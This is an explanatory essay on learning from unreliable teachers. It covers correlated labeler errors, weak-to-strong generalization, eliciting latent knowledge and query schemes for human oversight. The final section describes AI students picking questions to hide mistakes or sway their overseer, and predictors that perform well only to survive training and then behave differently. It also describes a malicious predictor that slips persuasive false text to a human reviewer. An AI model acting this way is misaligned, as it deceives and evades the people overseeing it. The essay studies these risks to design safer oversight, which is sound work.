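A second clerk with different scales would expose the problem. But asking more teachers helps only as far as they fail in different ways.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for this. If the votes of any two of $n$ teachers have a correlation of $\gamma$, then in terms of how much the vote share varies, their vote is worth that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

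independent teachers. With a correlation of 0.2, fifteen teachers are worth about four, and no number of teachers is worth more than five.

Questions that most teachers get wrong do lasting damage, while correlation alone only slows the student down. Suppose each teacher is right 95% of the time on ordinary questions but only 30% of the time on trick questions, which make up a tenth of the total. One teacher is right 88.5% of the time overall. A majority vote of a huge number of teachers gets every ordinary question right and every trick question wrong, so its accuracy is 90%, and adding more teachers doesn't change that.

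Language models seem to be this kind of crowd. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper presents this as evidence of collective knowledge, but if the questions had four options each, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about 98.7% of the time.

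Buying answers from different companies may help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so better models may be less useful for checking each other. Some of the apparent overlap in such studies may come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that all give the right answer are then all marked wrong.

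Disagreement between teachers is more informative to the student than agreement. If two teachers disagree on a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, whereas teachers who agree may just have learned the same mistake.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) drops four assumptions that active learning usually makes: that the teacher is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available, and charges the same for every question. The student chooses a question and a teacher together, weighing the likely value of the answer against its price.

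Suppose a student is learning to read medical scans. A junior doctor charges £2 per scan and a specialist charges £20. If the student picks evenly split questions and all errors are fresh, it can compare the two by the information each provides per pound:

| Teacher and scan | Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per answer | Bits per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor, ordinary scan | 20% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
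| Junior doctor, difficult scan | 45% | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Specialist, either kind | 2% | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The student should send ordinary scans to the junior doctor and difficult ones to the specialist. Even if the junior doctor declined half the ordinary scans and still charged for them, the value would fall only to 0.07 bits per pound, which is still higher than the specialist's. But this comparison assumes that the junior doctor's errors are independent. If the junior doctor always misreads a certain kind of shadow, buying more £2 answers won't correct the error, and the table greatly overstates their value.

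The student also has to learn the teachers' error rates. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* estimates them while the student chooses its questions, when no teacher's reliability is known at the start. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* treats learning as a planning problem where the student spends a fixed budget on teachers who may refuse to answer, make mistakes or charge different amounts for different cases. Planning ahead matters because an early question can be worth asking mainly for what it reveals about the teacher. But if the student estimates reliability from how often teachers agree, mistakes they share will make them all look more reliable than they are.

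### Learning where a cheap teacher goes wrong

A student with access to a trusted expert can check the teacher more directly. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, also use the example of a junior and a senior doctor. The junior doctor's mistakes may fall on any kind of scan, and the student has to find out which kinds.

The student can train a second classifier to predict where the two doctors differ, then ask the expert about those cases and the junior doctor about the rest. Zhang and Chaudhuri point out that whenever this classifier misses a difference, the student accepts a wrong answer as correct. These misses may follow a pattern, so they can bias the final rule however many scans the student collects.

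Their algorithm corrects this and goes through a series of rounds, each with half the permitted error of the one before:

1. The student finds the cases on which its surviving hypotheses disagree. It fills in the answers to all other cases itself.
2. It takes a random sample of the disputed cases and asks both doctors about each one.
3. It trains the second classifier on these pairs of answers. The classifier may miss only a very small share of the differences, and within that limit it sends as few cases as possible to the expert.
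4. It asks the expert about disputed cases where the classifier predicts a difference, and the junior doctor about the others. It then drops the hypotheses that fit the answers badly.

Training the second classifier only on disputed cases saves many expert answers. To learn the junior doctor's mistakes across all cases, the student would need a number of comparisons that grows as $1/\varepsilon$. If only 5% of cases are disputed, it needs about a twentieth as many.

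The method saves expert answers if the junior doctor agrees with the expert on a fair share of the cases near the boundary. If the junior doctor is mostly wrong there, the student automatically asks the expert more often in later rounds, and in the worst case the method saves nothing. The proof also uses very large constants. With 5% of cases in dispute and a permitted error of 1%, the formula for a single round requires at least hundreds of thousands of comparisons, even for the simplest kind of second classifier. So the result mainly shows that such a saving is possible and what it depends on.

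The student also needs an expert whose answers it can treat as correct. A cheap teacher can then answer many of the student's questions, but it can't replace the expert, because the student learns about the cheap teacher's mistakes only by comparing that teacher's answers with the expert's.

### Oversight as a problem of cost

People supervising an AI system can often get better answers by paying for them. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argues that making good supervision cheaper is a more central aim of scalable oversight than helping people judge what they could never judge unaided. He is mainly concerned with an AI that takes so many actions that nobody has time to judge them all, even though a person could judge any one of them given enough time.

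The argument depends on how capable the AI is. Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. It seems implausible to him that such a system could take a dangerous action that reviewers would miss even if they spent the project's whole budget on it, but very plausible that they would miss it in the time they can actually spend on each action. He accepts that this distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions.

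On this view, a teacher's error rate is partly a choice. Suppose a reviewer judging whether a code change is safe is wrong 40% of the time after six minutes, 10% after an hour and 5% after five hours. If errors are independent from one review to the next, one-hour reviews provide the most information, at 0.53 bits per hour, compared with 0.29 for six-minute reviews and 0.14 for five-hour reviews. The six-minute reviews probably provide less than 0.29, because ten quick looks at the same change are likely to miss the same flaw.

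Shlegeris suggests that the best strategy for training early transformative models may be to collect far fewer labels than people do now and pay much more for each, if larger models learn more from every example. Each choice of question would then matter more. He also distinguishes the number of judgements a budget can buy from the time each one takes to arrive. Delays are a bigger problem when the student waits for each answer before choosing its next question.

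*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and estimates the overseer's chance of success from the gap in their abilities. This is closer to the problem that Shlegeris considered less central, where spending more money may not produce a correct answer.

### Three budgets, and one small gain from choosing

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied the question of cost with language models. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is unusually direct. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and usually set the price of a label from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, at 10 cents. The student, Llama-3 8B, learned to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, training first on the cheap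 labels and then on the correct ones.

The best way to spend the money depended on the budget. With $64 or less, the student did best on cheap labels alone, because the budget bought too few correct ones to learn from. With about $1,000 or more, the budget bought enough correct labels, and spending on cheap ones wasted money. Between roughly $256 and $512, many cheap labels followed by some correct ones worked better than either kind alone.

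Mallen and Belrose also let the student choose which examples to buy correct labels for. After training on the cheap labels, it picked them by uncertainty sampling. These are the average accuracies on three of the tests, in per cent, each with the best mix of labels for that budget:

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 60 ± 3 | 70 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 | 87 ± 1 |
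| Most uncertain examples | 60 ± 2 | 70 ± 2 | 79 ± 1 | 82 ± 2 | 87 ± 1 |
| Random examples, with two sample answers in the prompt | 63 ± 7 | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 3 | 84 ± 1 | 88 ± 1 |

Letting the student choose what to ask helped at one of the five budgets, by two points. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance. At the two smallest budgets, the student had nothing to choose because the best plan was to buy no correct labels. At most budgets, adding two sample answers from the cheap labels to the prompt helped more than letting the student choose.

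Uncertainty sampling may also struggle here because it overlooks confident errors, including any consistent mistakes the student has picked up from the cheap teacher.

Choosing what to ask may save even less with larger students, because they can need so few labels anyway. Llama-3 70B needed fewer correct labels than the 8B model, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a test of general knowledge with only ten, the smallest number OpenAI's training service would accept. But the test questions probably resemble material the models had already seen in training, and Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how far their results apply to problems that challenge human experts. They also couldn't test what it takes to get a student above 99% accuracy, because the tests contain too many errors.

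## Can a strong student learn from a weak teacher by choosing its questions?

A strong student can probably use well-chosen questions to learn what a weaker teacher wants, but it can't use them to learn whether it should copy the teacher's mistakes, because the teacher's answers always fit copying at least as well as not copying. It needs evidence from another source to settle that. Several recent experiments supply such evidence, but in nearly all of them the student has no influence over which questions the teacher answers.

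### What a passive student achieves

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new cases, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

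The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 70%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 80% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family of 2023, so the figures are now history, but later work still starts from them:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
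|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Roughly 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The preference task is the closest of these to how developers actually use human judgements, and it had the worst result.

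Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels. This raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, and none of their methods worked in every setting.

Without the confidence reward, the students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, at least 10 of those 80 percentage points must come from cases the teacher got wrong, so the student has copied at least a third of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels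 once. With unlimited labels, Burns and colleagues expect a student trained this way to match the teacher exactly, mistakes included.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar result for linear regression. ("Active" in the title does not refer to choosing questions.) Their student beats its teacher exactly when the number of labels falls within a certain range. With fewer labels it has too little to learn from, and with more it fits the teacher's noise. A student with a weak teacher may therefore have a reason to limit its queries even when it could ask as many as it liked.

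### When disagreement is a good sign

A student that beats its teacher must disagree with it somewhere. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how the two are related. Let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Under certain conditions,

$$d(\text{student},\text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher},\text{truth}) - d(\text{student},\text{teacher}).$$

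The student improves on the teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it.

Suppose the correct postage depends only on weight, by a simple formula. The clerk mistakenly adds £1 to every quote, then adds or subtracts another £2 depending on mood. Half the quotes are therefore £3 too high and half are £1 too low, for an average squared error of 5. A student that can use only weight can't predict the clerk's mood, so the mood errors average out and it learns to quote £1 too much for every parcel. Its squared error is 1, which equals the clerk's error of 5 minus the average squared disagreement between student and clerk, which is 4.

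The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. The student has a set of rules it can learn, and it picks the one closest to the teacher's answers. If the set contains the true rule and every blend of any two of its rules, the lines from the student's rule to the teacher's and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version with limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth, which adds error terms to the inequality. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to students that predict probabilities, and warns against training too long on weak labels.

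Where the conditions hold, measuring the disagreement gives a lower bound on the student's gain without requiring the correct answers. It doesn't show how much error is left. A student can't improve by deliberately disagreeing more, because the theorem covers only the closest fit to the teacher's answers.

The student in the example couldn't represent the errors caused by the clerk's mood, so it dropped them, but it could represent the £1 overcharge and kept it. A more capable student that could read the clerk's mood would reproduce every quote exactly and be no more accurate than the clerk. Greater ability can therefore make it easier for a student to imitate its teacher's errors, which is a concern when the student is much more capable than the teacher.

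In the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which gives some reason for optimism. Pretraining may explain this. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simple model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and draw on its own pretraining for the hard ones. But Burns and colleagues caution that their students may never have learned what mistakes small language models make, whereas future systems will probably know a great deal about the mistakes people make and so could copy them more easily.

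### Experimenting on the teacher

A passive student has to make do with whatever labels it gets. A proposal made informally on an online forum would let it use the scientific method instead:

1. The student forms rival hypotheses about what the teacher wants and where the teacher makes mistakes.
2. It devises a case on which those hypotheses predict different answers.
3. It checks that the case is simple enough for the teacher to judge well, and otherwise looks for another.
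4. It asks, updates on the answer, and repeats.

The student chooses the questions with the highest expected information gain from those the teacher can answer. This requires estimating the student's uncertainty, for which the proposal suggests a committee of models or a method that needs less compute.

The proposal suits questions about what someone wants. Suppose a language model is writing billing software for an office manager who can't read code, and is uncertain whether deleting a customer's account should also delete their old invoices. The manager is a weak teacher of programming who can't judge the two versions of the program, but is the best available teacher on this point because they can easily say whether the invoices should stay.

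The student can also ask about mistakes it suspects the teacher is making. In the proposal's example, the student is confident that its teacher will prefer reply B to reply A because B contains subtle flattery. The teacher might like flattery, or might be fooled by it. More comparisons between flattering and plain replies won't show which is true, because the teacher picks the flattering one either way. But the student could point out the compliments and ask whether they make the reply better, and a teacher who was fooled will probably say no.

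This works because the teacher can recognise the mistake once someone points it out. A teacher who believes something false, or who can't follow the explanation, will give the same wrong answer to the new question.

### Truthful, or like the teacher?

Suppose a student learning to answer factual questions has two hypotheses about its task: "answer truthfully" and "answer as the teacher would". The two give the same answer when the teacher is right, so asking about those cases has no expected gain. They differ only when the teacher is wrong, and the teacher's answers in those cases support "answer as the teacher would".

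So the proposal's two requirements conflict. The student is supposed to ask only questions the teacher can judge well, but only questions the teacher gets wrong can separate these hypotheses.

Dropping the restriction makes things worse. Suppose the student starts with both hypotheses equally likely and allows a 5% chance that any answer is a slip. A yes-or-no question on which the hypotheses differ has an expected gain of 0.71 bits, much more than most questions, so an active student will look for such questions. Each wrong answer from the teacher multiplies the odds on "answer as the teacher would" by 19, so after three they are 6,859 to 1. A passive student whose teacher is wrong on one case in twenty would need about 60 random cases to become equally sure of the wrong hypothesis.

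A more careful student would add a third hypothesis, that it should answer truthfully and that its teacher makes predictable mistakes:

| Hypothesis | Teacher's predicted answer where the teacher is mistaken | What the student should answer there |
|---|---|---|
| Be truthful; the teacher only slips at random | Usually the true one | The true answer |
| Answer as the teacher would | The mistaken one | The mistaken answer |
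| Be truthful; the teacher errs predictably | The mistaken one | The true answer |

This student no longer has to conclude that it should copy the teacher. But its last two hypotheses predict the same answers to every query about a case, so however many such queries it makes, the answers can't change its relative confidence in the two.

The student could ask the teacher whether to be truthful, and the teacher would surely say yes. That answer helps a student that already takes the teacher's words at face value. But a student that has learned to say what its teacher would say can agree that truthfulness matters and still repeat the teacher's mistakes, because the teacher believes them.

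Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. The AI is good at predicting what the cameras will show, so if a thief plans to swap the diamond for a fake, the AI must in some sense know about the swap. Its developers train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using answers they give themselves after watching the footage.

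The reporter could learn to translate what the AI knows into plain language, or it could learn to work out what a person watching the footage would believe. Christiano and colleagues call the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. On footage that people understand, the two give identical answers and so do equally well in training. If people ever make a mistake, the human simulator does better in training because it makes the same mistake.

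If the developers let the reporter choose which footage to ask about, well-chosen queries can eliminate many rules. They can never eliminate the human simulator, because people would still answer from what they can see, and the human simulator predicts exactly those answers.

Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, so they show only that training might produce a human simulator. They think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural thing for a reporter to learn. They also describe cases where simulating a person would be simpler, for example when the AI represents the world in such fine detail that translating that detail into everyday objects takes a lot of work.

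### Evidence the teacher can't supply

The most direct remedy is a reliable answer to a question the teacher gets wrong, which could come from waiting to see what happens, from an expensive measurement, or from someone who set up the case and knows the truth. The two hypotheses predict different answers to that question, and the reliable answer favours being truthful.

Choosing questions well could greatly reduce the number of reliable labels the student needs. If the teacher is wrong on 5% of cases, only one random case in twenty can separate the hypotheses. A student that can predict its teacher's mistakes could use its limited reliable labels on exactly those cases, like the student that sent some scans to a junior doctor and others to a senior one. The student should look for cases where its own answer differs from the answer it expects the teacher to give. Uncertainty sampling isn't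 designed to find these cases, because the student may be sure of both answers.

A better-informed person can supply some of these labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest having someone operate the vault and try to fool the viewers. The operator knows which trick was used, so a reporter that imitates the viewers will get some answers wrong. But a reporter could then learn to check for every trick a person might think of and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

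Another remedy is to assist the teacher. AI systems could explain the evidence, point out flaws, or argue opposite sides of a question, so that the teacher gets more answers right. This enlarges the set of questions the student can usefully ask. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if the assistance works perfectly, teaching people everything the system has learned might take far more computation than training the system did. There could always be some cases that the assisted teacher still gets wrong.

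The remaining option is to train the student only on cases the teacher can judge and hope that it generalises to harder ones. Christiano and colleagues considered this strategy first for the vault. In the worst case it fails, because both reporters fit the easy cases perfectly. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence of a similar failure in practice. In a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, strong models behaved as intended on prompts their supervisor understood but remained misaligned on others.

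### Picking out the teacher's good answers

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, combined reliable labels with generalisation from one set of questions to another. They trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer was correct from the teacher's internal activations. This used questions with known answers from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. They then applied the network to five other sets of multiple-choice questions, kept the answers it trusted most, and trained the student on those. These are average accuracies, in per cent:

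| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random teacher answers | Trusted teacher answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Training on trusted answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. In the general-knowledge tests with Qwen3-0.6B as teacher, about 98% of the trusted answers were correct, although the teacher was correct only about half the time overall.

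For maths, the researchers trained the network on easier problems than the ones the student practised on. The smallest teacher solved about 4% of the problems in the final test, the AIME competition. Training on trusted answers improved an eight-billion-parameter student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%. The student reached 26.0% with unfiltered answers and 27.4% with correct ones. Filtering made little difference in maths because training on almost any of the teacher's answers helped. The network also became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

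This is close to the forum proposal's third step, since it picks out the cases the teacher can judge. But the teacher answers everything first and the student asks nothing. A human teacher would have no activations to read, so the student would have to judge reliability from the question and the answer.

### Letting the student overrule the teacher

*Alice* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) has the teacher answer every question 100 times. A much larger model, with about 70 billion parameters, compares a sample of those answers and describes where the teacher seems unsure. The student sees this description, the teacher's main answer and its own first attempt. The student then either keeps its attempt or writes a better one, and trains on the result.

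On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a student with three billion parameters scored 57.7% after passive training on the answers of a teacher half its size, which itself scored 48.2%. With Alice, the student scored 72.3%. When trained on the correct solutions, it scored only 61.3%. Much of Alice's benefit may therefore come from letting the student train on solutions in its own words.

It is hard to tell how much the weak teacher contributed, because the main comparison doesn't include a student trained on its own first attempts with no teacher. The model that writes the statements is also more than 20 times the size of the student and can probably solve these problems itself, so the statements may contain more than the teacher's doubts. A statement that the teacher is unsure about half of 48, for example, shows the student where to look for the mistake. On HotpotQA, which requires combining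 several facts, one student scored lower with Alice (22.1%) than with passive training (25.6%).

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closer to a decision about when to ask. Their student estimates the probability that it knows the answer to each question. Above 80%, it trains on its own answer. Below that, it uses the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. These are the accuracies for a 14-billion-parameter student with the very small GPT-2 as its teacher, in per cent:

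| Questions | Teacher | Student, all teacher labels | Student, selected labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 64.7 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 64.9 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| Everyday situations | 67.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 89.7 |

The student used other datasets with correct answers to learn to estimate its own knowledge, so it had some reliable labels. With a better teacher, removing the selection step lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points.

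The teacher had labelled everything in advance, so this did not reduce the number of answers it had to give. The same rule could reduce that number if the student asked only when it expected to fail. But the student would then never ask about questions it was confident about but got wrong. It would also rely on the teacher's answers to the questions it found hardest, which a weaker teacher may find even harder.

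The trust functions choose cases where the teacher is probably right, whereas Lang and colleagues choose cases where the student is probably wrong. A useful query should meet both conditions, and few queries may do so. Suppose a student is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and its teacher on 65%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the teacher can correct the student on 13% of questions. They will disagree on another 28%, where the student is right. If the teacher is right only on questions the student also gets right, it can't correct the student on any.

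### Asking for criticism

A teacher that can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution skips a step. Jin and colleagues had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers and let the stronger model revise them. When a critic with 3.8 billion parameters was paired with Phi-4, which has 14 billion, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions. With a different pair of models, the stronger one solved 45 out of 60 competition maths problems instead of 43.

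Revising also gives the student a second attempt, which may account for much of the improvement. Jin and colleagues compared revised answers with first attempts, but not with answers the student had revised without criticism. Another of their tests suggests that revising may help on some tasks even when the criticism is bad. In that test, they reused criticism that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find an example. On the instruction test, with 16 tries per question, the student succeeded at least once on 77.8% of questions without criticism, 90.8% with ordinary criticism and 88.0% with the harmful criticism. On the science questions, though, the benefit disappeared entirely with the harmful criticism.

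They then trained the student to give the improved answer without needing the criticism. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

Jin and colleagues chose training examples by keeping only criticism that led to a correct revised answer and seemed relevant and useful. This requires knowing the correct answers. Without them, someone would have to judge whether each revision was an improvement, and if the weak teacher did the judging, the student could again learn to give answers that merely win its approval. The student doesn't choose its queries either, because the teacher criticises every answer.

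A student that chooses its questions, however, might ask for criticism only of the steps it doubts, or ask a narrow question such as "Does this plan break any rule you care about?" The teacher could often answer such a question without being able to solve the problem.

### What a direct test would need

None of these five experiments lets the student choose its queries. Two experiments described earlier come closer to testing this question. The larger students in *INTERACT* wrote their own questions for smaller teachers, but those teachers could look up the answers. In the study by Oh and colleagues, students chose which pairs of replies to ask about, and one of the judges was a small, weak classifier. However, overall scores don't show whether a student has learned what is right or what its judge favors.

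There seems to be no experiment testing whether a stronger student that chooses its own questions learns the truth or the mistakes of a teacher that is worse at the task. One would be cheap to run with current models. Several copies of one student could receive the same number of answers from the same weak teacher, on cases picked at random, by uncertainty, or by the method in the forum proposal. Another group could also have a few reliable labels and choose where to use them. The researchers would know all the correct answers but use them only for those labels and for scoring.

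Experiments would have to score the teacher's repeated mistakes separately from its random ones. Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of cases, makes random mistakes on 20%, and always makes the same kind of mistake on the other 10%. A student that corrects every random mistake and copies every repeated one scores 90%. If the ceiling is 100%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap, which would beat most of the 2023 results. But it is still wrong on the 10% of cases that the experiment was meant to test.

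## What if the student chooses questions that serve its own ends?

A student that picks questions to suit itself can hide its mistakes, get the answers it wants, or change what its teacher thinks. The most dependable safeguard is to check random cases in addition to the ones the student picks, but finding rare faults this way can take more answers than the student saved by choosing its questions.

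So far, the student has mostly asked whatever would teach it the most, and it went wrong because its beliefs were poor. A more capable student could have reasons to ask something else. Experiments already provide evidence that language models can influence their own training.

### One check a day

Paul Christiano posed a problem that shows how much the choice of question matters. A system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a certain person would say. The person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one of the system's answers is unacceptable, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

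Christiano assumes that the system learns fast enough for about ten corrections to be enough, if each one addresses a question it is getting badly wrong. But if the person answers one random question each day and the system is wrong about just one, the person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking it. Ten corrections could take a million such days, or about 2,700 years.

He proposed asking questions on which candidate predictors disagree. Suppose there are $n$ predictors, one of them always gives the person's answer, and the person never makes a mistake. When two predictors disagree on a question, the person's answer eliminates at least one of them and never the correct one. As with the regulars at the bar, the system therefore needs at most $n-1$ such questions. If several predictors remain at the end, they all agree with the correct one, so it doesn't matter which the system uses.

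On any day without a disagreement, every answer is right. With 1,000 predictors there can be at most 999 bad days, or less than three years of them, even with a million questions a day. However, one mistake by the person could eliminate the correct predictor.

The system can't safely avoid these questions by following the majority of its predictors. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post by the researcher Michael Cohen, described a case in which one bad predictor disagrees with the rest on most decisions, and the rest are right. On one decision, though, all the bad predictors recommend the same disastrous action and only the good predictor disagrees. The system can't distinguish that decision from the others by counting predictors, so it has to ask every time.

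Another commenter sketched a way to ask less often, for yes-or-no decisions and a person who always answers consistently. Suppose the bad predictors have a total starting probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and the correct one has at least $\delta$. The system asks only when there is a disagreement and neither answer leads by more than $\varepsilon$. At first, each question removes about half the remaining probability. Once only about $\varepsilon$ is left, each question removes at least one predictor. The total is roughly

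$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $\delta$ is 0.1%, the system needs about 17 questions. But nobody knows how to find these two numbers for a real system, and one participant in the discussion thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more.

All this requires a list of predictors. Christiano was most interested in systems that don't keep one, such as a typical neural network. Such a system could try to predict which questions it will answer badly, but some answers are hard for any predictor to get right, and asking about those teaches little. The system should ask the questions on which it does much worse than a good predictor would, but Christiano knew of no method for finding them that works in the worst case.

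### When a predictor disagrees on purpose

In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor objected that searching for disagreements lets a malicious predictor choose what the person reads. The predictor can agree with the others on every ordinary question and differ on one very strange question, whose text might contain a persuasive false argument or harmful instructions. The search finds the disagreement and sends the question to the person. The person's answer eliminates the predictor, but only after the person has read the text.

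In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano describes one way a predictor might turn out to be malicious. Training keeps models that perform well, and a model with aims of its own might perform well only in order to survive training. It could then behave differently once its survival no longer depends on performing well. Christiano calls his examples outlandish, but argues that a scheme that fails when errors come at the worst moments probably has other flaws.

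Taylor's remedy is for the system to ask only about questions that arise naturally. It takes questions in the order they come in and answers each one before it sees the next. If the predictors that have done well so far agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, passes on the person's answer, and scores every predictor against it. Taylor notes that this resembles KWIK learning. A malicious predictor can still wait for a question that suits it, but a question from ordinary use is unlikely to harm the person who reads it. (This is less reassuring if strangers can send the system questions.)

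The drawback is that the system can't settle disagreements in advance, so it may have to stop and wait for a person at a bad moment, such as halfway through an urgent task. The limit on the total number of questions also doesn't restrict when they come. With 1,000 predictors, hundreds of disagreements could arise on the first morning, but the person in Christiano's setup can answer only one question a day.

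Taylor suggests a partial solution: the system forecasts which questions are likely to come up and asks early about one on which the predictors disagree. She wants this search to be deliberately weak, so it shouldn't look inside the predictors or consider a huge number of possibilities. By choosing among 1,000 forecast questions, a malicious predictor can pass on at most about 10 bits of information, roughly two letters of text. If the system instead searched every possible paragraph, the predictor could write the whole paragraph itself.

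### A student that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved guarantees for a similar student that imitates a teacher's actions. The student keeps several models of the teacher and takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns 70% to the teacher braking and 30% to steering, while another assigns 40% and 60%. The student brakes with probability 40%, steers with probability 30%, and asks the teacher to act the remaining 30% of the time. It asks less often as the models come to agree.

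With high probability, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the teacher in charge remains unlikely with the student in charge. Cohen and colleagues also simulated a travel agency in which the student had about half a million possible models of the teacher. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the student asked the teacher an average of 487 times per run, and none of the simulated clients left.

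The proven limits are much looser than this result. With the simulation's settings, and all models equally likely at the start, the theorem caps the sum of the cubed query probabilities at about $10^{50}$. That sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length, so here the theorem guarantees nothing about how often the student asks. The theorem also requires one of the student's models to describe the teacher exactly, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. Their strongest results also assume that the teacher later behaves the same whether the student asked or acted alone, an assumption that a manipulative question would break.

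*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses the same cautious student to restrain a second system that is learning to maximise a reward. If the student is cautious enough, keeping the second system close to the student is at least as strict as keeping it close to the teacher. An ordinary average of all the models is a weaker restraint, because the second system can exploit far-fetched possibilities that the average doesn't quite rule out. The cautious student is theoretical, though, and building it in full would take far too much computation.

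### Noticing that the examples are ambiguous

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes inductive ambiguity identification, a related problem without a malicious predictor. The student has to notice when its examples leave the right answer open, and ask the person only then.

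In an old story, an army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise brightness. A better student would have noticed that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds and asked about that case.

*Identifying ambiguous inductions* points out that a student can choose informative questions and still not notice that the person may have had another idea in mind. For example, a student that has already settled on brightness might ask about pictures of medium brightness to find the exact cutoff, and end up with a very precise version of the wrong rule.

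Taylor and colleagues saw KWIK learning as a promising start, but its useful guarantees require one of the student's hypotheses to be correct. One extension drops part of this requirement, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple linear rules. The cases may also change in response to the student. For example, the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learn the system is in use.

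A commenter on *Identifying ambiguous inductions* argues that a moderately sophisticated system could work out for itself what people would say about a Soviet tank under clouds, and that the hard part is getting it to care about the answer and ask when it should. This view seems more plausible as students become more capable, and it makes Taylor's malicious predictor more relevant than the tank story.

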